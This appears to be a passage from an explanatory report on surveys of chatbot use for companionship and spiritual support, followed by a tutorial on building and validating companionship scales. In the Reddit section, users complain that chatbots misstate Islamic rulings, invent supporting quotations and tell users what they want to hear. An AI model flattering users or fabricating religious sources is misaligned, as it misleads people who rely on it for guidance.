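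The problem is greater in the study by Manoli and colleagues, who acknowledge that their focus on heavy users may leave out the experiences of people who use chatbots casually or have stopped. All 15 Replika interviewees reported benefits, but this is much less surprising given that each was still using Replika for more than three hours a week.

Several interviewees had turned to a chatbot after a divorce or a move. People in that position may stop using it because they have made new friends, not because it disappointed them. A survey of current users would miss these successes too. Unless researchers ask people why they stopped, they can't tell whether the missing answers would make the results more or less favorable.

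Polls of all adults can include former users. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), a poll of 504 US adults, 47% said chatbots had made no difference to their sense of social connection, 16% said chatbots had made it worse, and 10% said they had made it better. The remaining 26% had never used one. In the firm's poll of another 496 people, *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), more people reported an improvement in loneliness (10%) than a worsening (5%).

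These results are far less positive than Elon's 77% who often or sometimes feel better after using AI. Survivorship is one possible reason. Others are that Verasight offered "no change" and "worse" as answers alongside "better", asked about people's social lives rather than their mood after a chat, and included people who use chatbots only for work. The two polls also found different shares of people who have never used a chatbot (26% and 40%), and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps some people who had never discussed loneliness with a chatbot chose "never" in the second poll because the question did not seem to apply.

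### What the wider public accepts

In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 Global Dialogues surveys, 54% of participants considered AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but 17% accepted AI as a romantic partner and 11% would consider a romantic relationship with an AI themselves. These participants probably use AI more than most people, so acceptance may be lower in the general population.

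The first question describes someone who is lonely, so respondents may also answer out of sympathy. They may accept a chatbot as better than nothing for that person without thinking it a good substitute for friends.

One in five participants said they would rely on emotional support from AI knowing that it isn't "genuine". 36% had at some point felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. This figure combines two different experiences. Many of the interviewees in the ChatGPT and Replika study, for example, felt understood by a chatbot without suspecting that it was conscious.

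Participants were much stricter about children. Although 81% considered AI a valuable educational tool for children, 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it, and 73% supported actively discouraging attachment. Parents were less strict than people without children, perhaps because they use AI companions more themselves.

The difference between the answers about adults and children is hard to measure exactly because the questions differed. One was about whether companions are acceptable for lonely people, and the others were about dependence and attachment in children. Someone can accept a chatbot for a lonely widower and still fear that he will become dependent on it.

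## What users and the public say about spiritual support

Most Americans think AI should have no role in questions of faith, yet nearly a third consider its spiritual advice as trustworthy as a pastor's. Some people already ask chatbots such questions. These findings come from separate surveys about approval, trust and use. People who trust AI's advice may never ask for it, and some who do ask may feel uneasy about it.

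### How many people use AI for spiritual purposes

In Elon University's 2026 survey, 26% of companion users explored "spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs" with AI. Companion users made up 27% of US adult internet users, so about 7% of all adult internet users (0.27 × 0.26), or more than 15 million people, did this.

The 7% figure may be too high or too low as an estimate of spiritual support. It could be too high because it includes people who discuss only philosophy, such as a student who argues with ChatGPT about free will, and too low because it leaves out people who ask AI about the Bible but don't use it for any of the seven purposes that define a companion user.

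Spiritual use is much more common among practising Christians. Barna's *Insights on Tech, Media and Faith in 2026* (2026) reports that roughly four in ten of them said AI had helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. Barna, an American company that researches faith and culture, surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December.

In another release from the same survey, Barna found that about a third of practising Christians had used AI for spiritual guidance or Bible-related questions in the past month. If a quarter of all adults were practising Christians, that would be about 8% of adults, so Barna's and Elon's results may be fairly close.

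Faith is a minor use of AI even among practising Christians. Questions about scripture or spiritual guidance came near the bottom of the list of uses, well below looking things up, learning how to do a task, getting advice on a decision and improving a piece of writing. But 44% of practising Christians use AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults and 29% of non-practising Christians, so even a minor use reaches many of them.

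Pastors use AI less. Only 16% use it often in their personal lives, and 45% use it "not very much" or "not at all", but 41% use it to prepare for Bible study, which is often part of their job.

The Christian Post reports in *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) that OpenAI puts religion-related requests to ChatGPT at 70 million a week. The figure is based on a count of requests from September 2025 to September 2026, not a survey of users.

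People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, the 70 million requests would be about 0.4% of a week's messages.

*In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026), a paper on religion and moral advice from AI, reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026. Even if each of the 70 million weekly requests about religion came from a different person, fewer than 8% of users would have made one. The true share must be lower, because some people make several requests.

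### What people ask for

Much of this use looks more like study than counselling. Of the 70 million weekly requests, OpenAI classed 22 million as study of religious texts and 16 million as questions about religious practices and holidays. About 16 million more, or 23% of the total, concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity were about Bible passages, and another 13% were about worship, sermons or church practices. Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and those about Christianity around Easter.

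People who ask chatbots about religion aren't always believers. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some people may be trying to learn about other faiths. Others may be doing homework or preparing to attend a friend's wedding.

In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions to find out why people take spiritual questions to chatbots. They collected the latest 500 posts from each of 11 forums. Four were about Islam, Hinduism, Christianity and Buddhism, one was about spirituality in general, and the rest were about AI companions, mental health and the future of technology. The researchers discarded irrelevant posts and sorted the remaining 5,370 and their comments by theme. The posts cannot show how common each experience is, and people who post about AI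 and religion may have unusually strong opinions.

Some people used a chatbot because they had nobody suitable to ask. One Buddhist wanted help with the Heart Sutra, a short and difficult scripture, but the only teachers nearby belonged to a group this person distrusted, so AI seemed better than nothing. Huang and colleagues found more than 20 similar discussions. Another Buddhist asked ChatGPT a complex question and found the answer so accurate and compassionate that a separate Buddhist chatbot seemed hardly worth building.

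Others wanted comfort. A Christian described turning to ChatGPT more than to God when prayers about anxiety, relationships and mental health seemed to go unanswered, and was worried that the faith-based guidance helped. Another user described a grieving friend who began spending hours a day with ChatGPT and gave up their weekend visits to Buddhist centres. The user thought the conversations were healing in the short term but was unsure about the long term.

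Most contributors to the Muslim and Christian discussions were sceptical of chatbots as sources of religious information. One warned that ChatGPT often misstates Islamic rulings on what is permitted and forbidden, and sometimes invents quotations to support its answers. Several objected that chatbots tell users what they want to hear, whereas scripture may contain things they would rather not hear. When one user said ChatGPT had shown the Quran to be contradictory, others replied that ChatGPT's explanations lacked context.

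Huang and colleagues treat spiritual reflection as a way of meeting the need for autonomy, the sense that one's choices follow from one's own values, and discuss it separately from companionship and coping with distress. But for some people, emotional and spiritual support can come from the same conversation. The Christian with unanswered prayers was asking about anxiety and relationships, and the grieving friend was looking for consolation.

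People who use AI for spiritual reasons also vary widely in their beliefs. DeRose (2026) interviewed a Jewish Californian, a Virginian who practises witchcraft and a conservative Christian from Texas, among others, for *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, a story for the American broadcaster NPR. The story describes such users as "a small but devoted group", which fits Elon's figure of 7%.

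### Trust in AI's spiritual advice

Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30% of US adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Among practising Christians, 34% agreed and 60% disagreed.

A person can agree with the statement without trusting AI, because it compares two sources of advice. An atheist who would take spiritual advice from neither could agree, as could someone who has lost faith in the clergy. Practising Christians presumably think better of pastors, so their 34% is stronger evidence of trust in AI. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which may have raised both figures.

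Younger adults were more likely to agree. Among Gen Z (born from about 1997), 39% did, as did 44% of Millennials (born from about 1981 to 1996). If these two generations make up about 45% of adults, only around 20% of older people agreed. This may be because younger adults trust AI more, trust pastors less, or both.

Barna also asked people how much they would trust AI's advice in various areas of life. The table shows the shares who would trust it "completely" or "somewhat" in four of these areas.

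| Area of life | Practising Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling happy and content | 56% | 11% |
| Having a sense of meaning or purpose | 54% | 6% |
| Building meaningful relationships | 53% | 8% |
| Growing spiritually | 48% | 12% |

Barna found that 48% of practising Christians trusted AI "completely" or "somewhat" with spiritual growth, the lowest figure among the seven areas for which it published their answers. The highest was 61%, for achieving financial stability. The 13-point range is narrow, which suggests that many practising Christians see faith as one more subject on which AI might give useful advice. Because Barna combined the two answers, a large part of the 48% may trust AI only somewhat.

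The question was also hypothetical. Among practising Christians, 48% would trust AI with their spiritual growth, but only about 33% had asked it for spiritual guidance or help with the Bible in the past month, so at least 15% would trust it but had not recently used it this way. Among pastors, 41% use AI to prepare for Bible study but only 12% would trust it with spiritual growth, so at least 29% use it for preparation without trusting it with spiritual growth. Advice on spiritual growth is much harder to check than a chatbot's summary of a passage, which a pastor can compare with a commentary.

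Practising Christians trusted AI more than non-practising Christians did in nearly every area. Practising Christians also use AI more often, so religious commitment may not be the reason for their greater trust. People may come to trust AI by using it, or use it more because they already trust it.

### How precise Barna's figures are

Small differences between Barna's groups may be due to chance. Barna gives margins of error of 2.0 percentage points for adults and 2.8 for pastors, but simple random samples of these sizes would have margins of about 2.5 and 4.7 points at the usual 95% confidence level. The margin for practising Christians must be wider than for all adults. If they were a quarter of the sample, about 380 people, the 34% who consider AI as trustworthy as a pastor would have a margin of nearly five points. The four-point difference between them and the general public (30%) is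 therefore weak evidence that the groups really differ. The 36-point gap between practising Christians and pastors on spiritual growth is far too large to be due to chance.

Barna used quotas to match the adult population on age, gender, race, region, education and income. Neither Barna nor YouGov, in Elon's survey, matched respondents on interest in technology. The pastors were all Protestant, so their answers cannot be generalized to Catholic priests, rabbis or imams.

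Barna's releases also round the same results differently. In the May release, Barna writes in the summary that "one in three" adults consider AI's spiritual advice as trustworthy as a pastor's, but gives the figure as 30% in the text. For a random sample of 1,514, one third would fall just outside the margin of error around 30%. In February, Barna had written "nearly one in three", as did Gloo, its partner on the project, in *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans' Lives*.

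Both February releases give "two in five" for Gen Z and Millennials together. That agrees with the separate figures of 39% for Gen Z and 44% for Millennials, but a reader who applies it to Millennials alone will get 40%, which is too low.

Christianity Today has described Gloo as a technology platform for ministry leaders, so the company stands to gain if churches conclude that AI matters to their members. This is a reason for caution about the headlines, though it does not make the answers wrong. Both companies announced that AI is "becoming" a spiritual authority, but a survey from one month cannot show a trend, and people who rate AI's advice as highly as a pastor's have not said that they would defer to either.

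### What worries the same respondents

The practising Christians who were open to AI's advice also expressed a great deal of concern about its effect on religion.

| Concern about AI | Practising Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|
| It misinterprets scripture | 83% | 94% |
| People lose their faith because of it | 73% | not reported |
| It replaces pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |
| It begins to act as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |

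Among all US adults, 74% were concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture. Pastors worried more than practising Christians about this and about AI becoming a replacement for God, but less about AI taking over the pastor's role. This may be because pastors know better how much of their work, such as hospital visits and funerals, a chatbot cannot do.

Among practising Christians, 48% would trust AI with spiritual growth and 83% worry that it misinterprets scripture. At least 31% must therefore do both (48 + 83 − 100), which is about two thirds of those who would trust it. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, called the combination "genuinely confounding".

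People can trust AI and still worry about it if the trust and the worry concern different things. A person may trust AI "somewhat" because they expect to notice when it misreads a verse, but worry about people who know the Bible less well. They may also find AI useful for planning a week of Bible reading but fear what would happen if a whole congregation stopped asking its pastor for advice. The Christian on Reddit who turned to ChatGPT after unanswered prayers had a more personal worry, which arose because the advice helped.

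Barna states that the Christians most open to AI are often the most unsettled by it. The published percentages show that openness and worry overlap, but not that the most open Christians worry more. To show that, Barna would have to publish the level of concern separately for people who trust AI and people who don't.

About a third of practising Christians want guidance from their pastor on how to deal with AI, but only 12% of pastors feel comfortable teaching about it. The 12% who would trust AI with spiritual growth were answering a different question.

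### Whether AI should advise people about faith

Public approval is much lower than Barna's figures on trust might suggest. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 73% of US adults wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Pew surveyed 5,023 members of its randomly recruited panel in June 2025.

Americans objected less to AI in other personal matters than in advising on faith. About two thirds wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. While 46% accepted at least a small role for it in mental health support, at most 27% accepted any role in advising on faith, so the public distinguishes clearly between emotional and spiritual support. General opposition to AI cannot explain this difference, because 74% of the same people accepted at least a small role for it in weather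 forecasting.

OpenAI also says that AI should not replace religious guidance. Its researchers wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth" and that this role belongs to individuals, religious leaders and congregations. Yet the company counts about 16 million requests a week about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. That count cannot show whether people use a chatbot instead of a congregation or in addition to one.

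People may also encounter religion in a chatbot's answer without asking for it, for instance when they ask about grief. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports on a study by researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, who surveyed 1,125 US adults in May 2026. Each participant gave ten ratings of whether religion should be expected in answers to ethical and personal questions. The researchers also tested 27 language models on 150 questions about subjects such as marriage, addiction and meaning. They argue that a chatbot should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. A rule to always avoid religion, or always include it, would fail some users.

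### How use, trust and disapproval fit together

The national figures barely conflict. Pew found that 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about faith, and Barna found that 30% consider AI's spiritual advice as trustworthy as a pastor's. These add up to 103%, so if both surveys described the same population, as few as 3% of adults could hold both views, and the margins of error could account for even that overlap. The 7% of internet users in Elon's survey who explored their beliefs with AI could all be among the other 27% in Pew's.

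Barna's highest figures describe a minority of the population. If practising Christians are a quarter of adults, the 48% of them who would trust AI with spiritual growth amount to 12% of all adults. Pew's 73% is a share of all adults, including those who have no religion and those who never use AI.

The questions also differ in that Pew asked what role AI should play in society, while Barna asked how willing people were to trust it in areas of their own lives. A woman who asks ChatGPT to explain a psalm may see this as similar to consulting a commentary, and still sincerely tell Pew that AI should not advise people about God. Many users could do the same, because much of the religious use that OpenAI counted was about texts, practices and holidays.

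Timing may explain some of the difference. Pew ran its survey in June 2025, five months before Barna and almost a year before Elon, and opinion may have shifted as more people tried chatbots. Only repeating Pew's question would show whether it did.

### Evidence from other countries and religions

Barna, Pew and Elon all surveyed Americans, and Barna's most detailed results are about Christians. Evidence on other countries and religions is limited, and most of it does not measure spiritual support directly.

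The 2025 Global Dialogues come closest to a worldwide comparison. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 55% of participants trust AI chatbots, which ranked above faith leaders, civil servants and corporations. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher.

This ranking measures trust in general, not trust on spiritual matters. Someone may trust a chatbot because it gives reliable answers about recipes and spreadsheets, and still take a crisis of faith to their own imam. The category "faith leaders" also includes leaders of religions that a person rejects, so people may rate the group lower than they would rate a leader they know. The result shows that people who take part in online studies think well of chatbots, but not that they prefer AI to clergy for spiritual guidance.

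OpenAI's count covers more religions than the American surveys, and its results are very different from what one might expect from them. About 45% of religion-related requests concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. Islam does not have more followers than Christianity, so the number of believers alone cannot explain its lead. Perhaps Muslims ask more often about daily observance, such as which foods are permitted, or ChatGPT is especially popular in some Muslim countries.

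Islam accounts for the most requests, but the American surveys offer almost no detail on it. Huang and colleagues found scepticism among Muslims on Reddit, but this fills little of the gap because all the posts were in English, and the people who warn others against ChatGPT may not be the ones who use it.

People also use AI for spiritual purposes outside organised religion. Religion News Service reports that both new and experienced tarot readers have begun to work with AI. It cites a 2025 Pew survey in which nearly a third of Americans said they consult tarot, astrology or something similar at least once a year. Many of them may never see a pastor, so Barna's comparison between AI and pastors has little to do with their choices. They might instead be choosing between a chatbot and a human tarot reader or a horoscope. Zheng et al. describe people who consult chatbots that play spiritual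 guides or even gods, including some who confess their moral failings to them.

The available figures give little detail on smaller religions. The five shares that The Christian Post reports from OpenAI's analysis add up to 86%, which leaves 14% for all other faiths and for requests tied to no particular faith. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks how the company recognises questions about modern Paganism and witchcraft. A request for a midwinter ritual, for example, could come from a Pagan, a novelist or a teacher planning a lesson on folklore.

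## How a companionship scale is built

Most of the findings so far come from single questions, and small differences in wording changed the results a lot. Scales, which combine several items into one score, are less sensitive to wording, but researchers have to decide which items belong together and whether they measure one thing or several.

Jaime Banks's machine companionship scale is a good example because Banks reports most of the steps, from a definition and 54 candidate statements to the final twelve.

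### Writing and reviewing the items

Banks started from the definition of machine companionship that Banks and Li had proposed. That definition gave the scale five facets to cover: the presence of two parties, coordination between them, value for its own sake, duration, and positive feeling.

Banks first drew topics for each facet from the catalogue in Banks and Li's review. For example, the catalogue listed comfort, enjoyment and the sense of being understood under positive feeling, and routine and a bond that deepens under duration. Banks then used public forum discussions of AI companions to find everyday wording and some topics missing from the academic literature, such as playfulness and the search for meaning.

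Banks and a second scholar wrote items separately, compared their lists and kept 54. Of these, 13 measured coordination, 12 measured value for its own sake, 11 measured positive feeling, and nine measured each of the other two facets. Four experts then checked whether the items represented their facets, repeated one another, contained hidden biases or used difficult language. Two were not native English speakers, which made them better placed to notice confusing phrases.

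After the review, Banks cut the list to 44 items. Some of the discarded items did not clearly fit a facet. Others were reverse-worded, meaning that disagreement would count towards a high companionship score. Banks removed these because they were not true opposites of companionship. For instance, a person can feel alone in company, so feeling alone is not the opposite of being together.

Without reverse-worded items, researchers have more trouble detecting acquiescence. When all the items are worded in the same direction, a person who agrees out of habit scores high on every one, which makes the items look more closely related than they are.

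Each item in the final version begins "My connection with", followed by the name of the person's companion, and people rate their agreement on a seven-point scale. They are therefore rating the connection rather than the machine, which they might consider clever or well designed without feeling any bond with it.

Banks then gave the 44 items to people who use AI for social purposes. Respondents had to paste in two conversations with their AI companion to show that they had a companion. After Banks removed people who rushed, missed attention checks, didn't supply conversations or named a voice assistant such as Alexa, 467 remained. That met a common rule of thumb of at least ten respondents per item, or 440 for this scale.

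### What factor analysis does

Nobody can observe companionship directly, so researchers infer it from items whose answers rise and fall together. Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains such patterns by assuming that one or more unobserved qualities, called factors, lie behind the answers. In its simplest form, the assumption is:

item = loading × factor + error

The factor is how much of the quality a person has, and the loading is how strongly the item reflects the factor. The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as an odd word in the item. When an item depends on a single factor, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the loading is the correlation between the item and the factor. With a loading of 0.8, the factor accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in answers to the item, and error accounts for the other 36%.

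The equation also predicts how strongly items correlate with each other. If two items reflect the same factor and their errors are unrelated, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Two items with loadings of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64. If the items reflect different factors, their correlation is the product of their loadings and the correlation between the factors.

The table below uses invented data. Four items each have a loading of 0.8, two on a personal growth factor and two on a bonding factor, and the factors correlate at only 0.2.

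| | Inspires me | Makes me better | Strong bond | Mutual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspires me | 1 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Makes me better | 0.64 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Strong bond | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Mutual care | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1 |

The answers fall into two clear groups. People who say that their companion inspires them usually also say that it makes them better, but these answers are only weakly related to whether they feel a strong bond.

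In a real study, researchers start with only the correlations and use a computer to find loadings that reproduce them as closely as possible. Many sets of loadings do this equally well, so the researchers "rotate" the solution, which means choosing a set in which each item loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest. Banks used a rotation that allows the factors to correlate, which is sensible because someone who finds a relationship inspiring will often feel bonded too.

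### How researchers choose the number of factors

A computer will extract as many factors as a researcher requests, so the researcher needs a way to decide how many to keep. One common guide is the eigenvalue, which measures how much of the items' total variation a factor captures. Each standardised item contributes one unit of variation. Under Kaiser's rule, researchers keep factors with eigenvalues above 1, since a factor that captures less variation than a single item contributes summarises very little.

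The four invented items have eigenvalues of 1.90, 1.38, 0.36 and 0.36, so Kaiser's rule correctly gives two factors. If the factors correlated at 0.7 instead of 0.2, the correlations between items in different groups would rise from 0.13 to 0.45, and the eigenvalues would be 2.54, 0.74, 0.36 and 0.36. Kaiser's rule would then give only one factor, although the data came from two. With five items in each group, the second eigenvalue would be 1.32 and the rule would again give two, which is one reason to write plenty of items for each quality.

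Kaiser's rule can also find too many factors, because even random answers produce some eigenvalues above 1. In parallel analysis, researchers generate random data with the same number of people and items, and keep only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random data. They may also plot the eigenvalues in order and look for the point where the steep drop levels off. Finally, they check whether the items in each factor make sense together.

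Banks does not report which rule led to two factors, but the published percentages offer a clue. The first factor explains 61.01% of the variation and the second 11.07%. If these percentages refer to the final twelve items, the eigenvalues are about 7.3 and 1.3, so the second factor would pass Kaiser's rule. The first factor is far larger, which suggests that all twelve items have a lot in common.

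Banks kept an item only if it had a loading of at least 0.60 on one factor and no more than 0.40 on any other. Removing an item changes the loadings of those that remain, so Banks repeated the analysis after each round of cuts. By the third round, Banks had dropped 32 of the 44 items, and the remaining 12 met both requirements.

### Why five facets became two factors

Banks named the factors Eudaimonic Exchange and Connective Coordination. "Eudaimonic" comes from Aristotle's word for a life in which a person realises their potential. The seven Eudaimonic Exchange items concern growth, meaning and a rewarding give-and-take. The five Connective Coordination items concern being in step with the companion and bonded to it.

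| "My connection with (name) …" | Planned facet | Factor | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a purposeful exchange | Coordination | Eudaimonic Exchange | 0.84 |
| makes me better | Positive feeling | Eudaimonic Exchange | 0.81 |
| is fulfilling | Positive feeling | Eudaimonic Exchange | 0.80 |
| is inspiring | Positive feeling | Eudaimonic Exchange | 0.76 |
| is meaningful in my life | Value for its own sake | Eudaimonic Exchange | 0.74 |
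| is satisfying | Positive feeling | Eudaimonic Exchange | 0.72 |
| is collaborative | Coordination | Eudaimonic Exchange | 0.72 |
| involves just being in each other's presence | Coordination | Connective Coordination | 0.86 |
| means focusing on one another | Coordination | Connective Coordination | 0.85 |
| involves experiencing things together | Coordination | Connective Coordination | 0.77 |
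| involves mutual care | Two parties | Connective Coordination | 0.76 |
| is a strong bond | Two parties | Connective Coordination | 0.64 |

The five facets divide companionship by meaning, but factor analysis groups items by how people answer them, so the factors need not match the facets. Banks expected some mixing because the facets overlap, since an item about coordination implies that there are two parties to coordinate. The coordination items split between the two factors. People who called the connection collaborative also tended to call it inspiring, while those who reported "being in each other's presence" tended to report mutual care.

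No item about duration remained in the final scale. How long a relationship has lasted may have little to do with how close it feels, since people can know each other for years without becoming close. Consistent with this, Banks found that people who spent more hours a week with their companion scored higher on both factors, but scores were unrelated to how many months ago they had created the companion.

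Banks considers duration an inherent part of machine companionship, but the scale does not measure it, so someone who created a companion last week can get the highest score. Researchers who accept the full definition therefore need to ask separately how long the relationship has lasted.

The scale also barely measures whether people value the relationship for its own sake. Of the twelve items first written to measure this, only "meaningful in my life" remains, and people can find a relationship meaningful because it helps them at work. A high score therefore shows that a person finds the connection rewarding or close, but not necessarily that they value it for its own sake.

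### Checking the scale against other measures

If two factors are distinct, they should relate differently to other measures. Banks used regression to predict several such measures from the two scores. Each coefficient below is the average difference in a measure, in standard deviations, between people who are one standard deviation apart on one factor but equal on the other.

| Other measure | Eudaimonic Exchange | Connective Coordination |
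|---|---|---|
| Practical motives for using the companion | 0.78 | −0.16 |
| Pleasant feelings towards it | 0.48 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Overlap between the self and the companion | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Belief that it can feel and experience things | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.66 |
| Relatedness need satisfaction | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.52 |

Eudaimonic Exchange is associated with usefulness and pleasant feelings, while Connective Coordination is associated with closeness and the belief that the companion has experiences. The value of 0.78 for practical motives fits poorly with the original definition, because Banks had expected people who value a connection for its own sake to have weaker practical motives. Banks concluded that the definition should also allow for self-interest.

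Further analysis suggested two patterns of companionship. In one, both factors are associated with practical motives and a feeling that the AI provides companionship. In the other, Connective Coordination is high relative to Eudaimonic Exchange, practical motives are weaker, and people see the AI as able to feel.

The roles people gave their companions also support the distinction. Those who called theirs a friend, partner, spouse or sibling averaged 4.90 on Connective Coordination, compared with 3.18 for people who called theirs an assistant, collaborator or employee. The averages on Eudaimonic Exchange were much closer, at 5.62 and 4.96, which suggests that people can find an assistant inspiring even though few feel bonded to one.

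The scale may be worse at telling the most attached users apart. When Sahandi and Banks grouped the same 467 people by how similar their answers were, the group with the closest relationships, about 6.5% of the sample, averaged 6.95 out of 7 on Eudaimonic Exchange. Their scores could hardly rise even if their relationships later deepened.

### Testing the structure on a second sample

The original factor analysis was exploratory, meaning Banks used the data to determine which items belonged together. This can pick up chance patterns, especially after a researcher has discarded most of the items. Banks therefore gave the twelve remaining items to another 249 people and ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher assigns each item to a factor in advance and tests how well that model reproduces the correlations in the new data.

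The results were mixed. The CFI, a common index that compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, was 0.942. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The RMSEA, which measures the remaining mismatch after allowing for the model's complexity, was 0.098, and values above 0.08 usually count as a weak fit. Banks called this adequate but not ideal, and described the model as a reasonable fit overall.

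The two factors correlated at 0.70 in the first sample and 0.77 in the second, which means they share 49% to 59% of their variation. Because of this overlap, Banks also tested a model with a single factor, but it fitted much worse. Banks gives its RMSEA as 1.015, which is probably a misprint. The other published figures imply about 0.17, compared with 0.098 for the two-factor model.

Some links with other measures changed in the new sample. Relatedness need satisfaction, for instance, rose with both factors instead of only with Connective Coordination, so the difference between the factors is less certain than the first sample suggested. Banks recruited both samples in the same way, from English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom, so the second can show only whether the results hold for similar people, not for those in other languages or cultures.

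Banks and Li later used the scale, with reworded items, in an experiment for *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026). Half of the 46 participants read that a Replika character had a mind and feelings, and the other half read that it was only a program. They all then talked to the character for 15 minutes and rated its potential as a companion. Those who had read that it had a mind gave higher ratings for Connective Coordination but not for Eudaimonic Exchange.

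This supports treating the factors as separate, although they correlated at 0.78 and the sample was small. The finding also concerns expectations after one short conversation, not an established relationship.

### What alpha and omega measure

Once researchers have grouped the items, they check the reliability of each score, or how consistently the items measure whatever they measure. The most common statistic is Cronbach's alpha. It compares the variation in people's total scores with the variation in the separate items. If the items tend to rise and fall together, the totals vary a lot and alpha is high. For standardised items, the formula is:

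alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. Seven items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 3.5 / 4, or 0.875. Twelve items with the same average correlation give 6 / 6.5, or about 0.92. The items in the longer scale are no more closely related, but alpha is higher because the error in each item has less effect on a total based on more items.

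A high alpha does not show that the items measure a single quality. A scale could have ten items about companionship and ten about neatness, with correlations of 0.5 between items on the same subject and zero between items on different subjects. The average correlation across all 20 items would be about 0.24, which gives an alpha of 0.86. Many researchers would call that good, although the total score would mean nothing. Researchers can also raise alpha by asking nearly the same question several times.

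Alpha has another weakness, which is that it treats all items as equally good measures of the factor. When they are not, and their errors are unrelated, alpha underestimates reliability. Omega avoids this by using the loadings themselves. For standardised items that reflect one factor, it is:

omega = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances)

Each item's error variance is 1 minus its squared loading. The seven loadings for Eudaimonic Exchange add up to 5.39, which is 29.1 when squared, and their error variances add up to 2.83. Omega is therefore 29.1 / (29.1 + 2.83), or about 0.91. Banks reports 0.93 for this factor and 0.92 for Connective Coordination. The 0.91 differs slightly from the reported 0.93 partly because the simple formula leaves out the items' weaker loadings on the other factor.

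In Banks and Li's experiment, omega was again 0.93 for Eudaimonic Exchange but 0.84 for Connective Coordination. Reliability is a property of a particular group's answers, so researchers need to recalculate it whenever they use a scale with a new group or change its wording.

### When researchers merge two factors

Banks kept two closely related factors apart, but Yutong Zhang and colleagues merged theirs when they faced a similar choice. For *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI. To measure how intensively people used chatbots, they adapted a seven-item scale from one about Facebook, as they explain in a preprint.

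They classed two of the items as behaviour: how much time people spent with chatbots each day, and how many chatbots they felt at ease talking to about private matters. The other five were statements to agree or disagree with:

- chatbots are part of their everyday activity
- chatbots have become part of their daily routine
- they are proud to tell people that they use chatbots
- they feel out of touch after a while without them
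- they would be sorry if chatbots were no longer available

Critics of the Facebook scale had argued that behaviour and emotional connection differ, so Zhang's team compared a one-factor model with a two-factor model. The two-factor model fitted better, with an RMSEA of 0.08 rather than 0.10 and a CFI of 0.98 rather than 0.96. The difference was statistically significant, but with more than a thousand respondents even a small improvement would be significant.

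The factors correlated at 0.88, so they shared about 77% of their variation, and the study's main results were much the same with one score or two. The researchers therefore combined all seven items into a single score. The items had different answer options, so the researchers standardised them to put hours a day and points of agreement on a comparable scale, then averaged them. The resulting score had an alpha of 0.86.

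The decision is reasonable, and a comparison with Banks's scale supports it. The usual test for comparing such models gives larger figures for larger samples. Divided by sample size, the gain from using two factors was about 19 times as large for Banks's items as for the intensity items. Banks's scale has more items, which may explain part of the difference, but the difference is still large.

The high correlation may also come from how the team classified the items. Feeling at ease with a chatbot about private matters is classed as behaviour but sounds more like trust, and two of the five "attitude" statements describe chatbots as part of a person's day, which is close to a report of behaviour. If both groups of items mix behaviour and emotional connection, they will correlate strongly even if the two concepts are fairly distinct. The two statements about daily life are also nearly identical,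 which helps raise alpha.

Merging the items also hides differences between people. Someone who chats for three hours a day and is ashamed of it may get the same score as someone who chats for 20 minutes and is proud of it. If the combined score is linked to well-being, the link could come from the time spent chatting, the pride or the sense of routine.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same scale in a later survey, *Living with AI Companions*, which questioned 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Average agreement with the statement about pride fell from 4.03 out of 7 to 2.84, about three times as far as agreement with the statement about everyday activity, which fell from 4.50 to 4.12. Some of the change may reflect who came back, because intensive users were less likely to return. Alpha was 0.86 in the first round and 0.82 in the second,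 which does not show how differently the two items changed.

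## How scales of attachment and love toward AI are validated

A scale can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. For example, people who consistently rate a dozen statements about their chatbot may be reporting how useful it is, not how attached they are. Researchers therefore also test a scale's validity, or how well it measures what it is meant to measure. No single statistic can establish this, so they look for several kinds of evidence, such as whether scores agree with those from similar scales and predict what people do.

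### Six instruments

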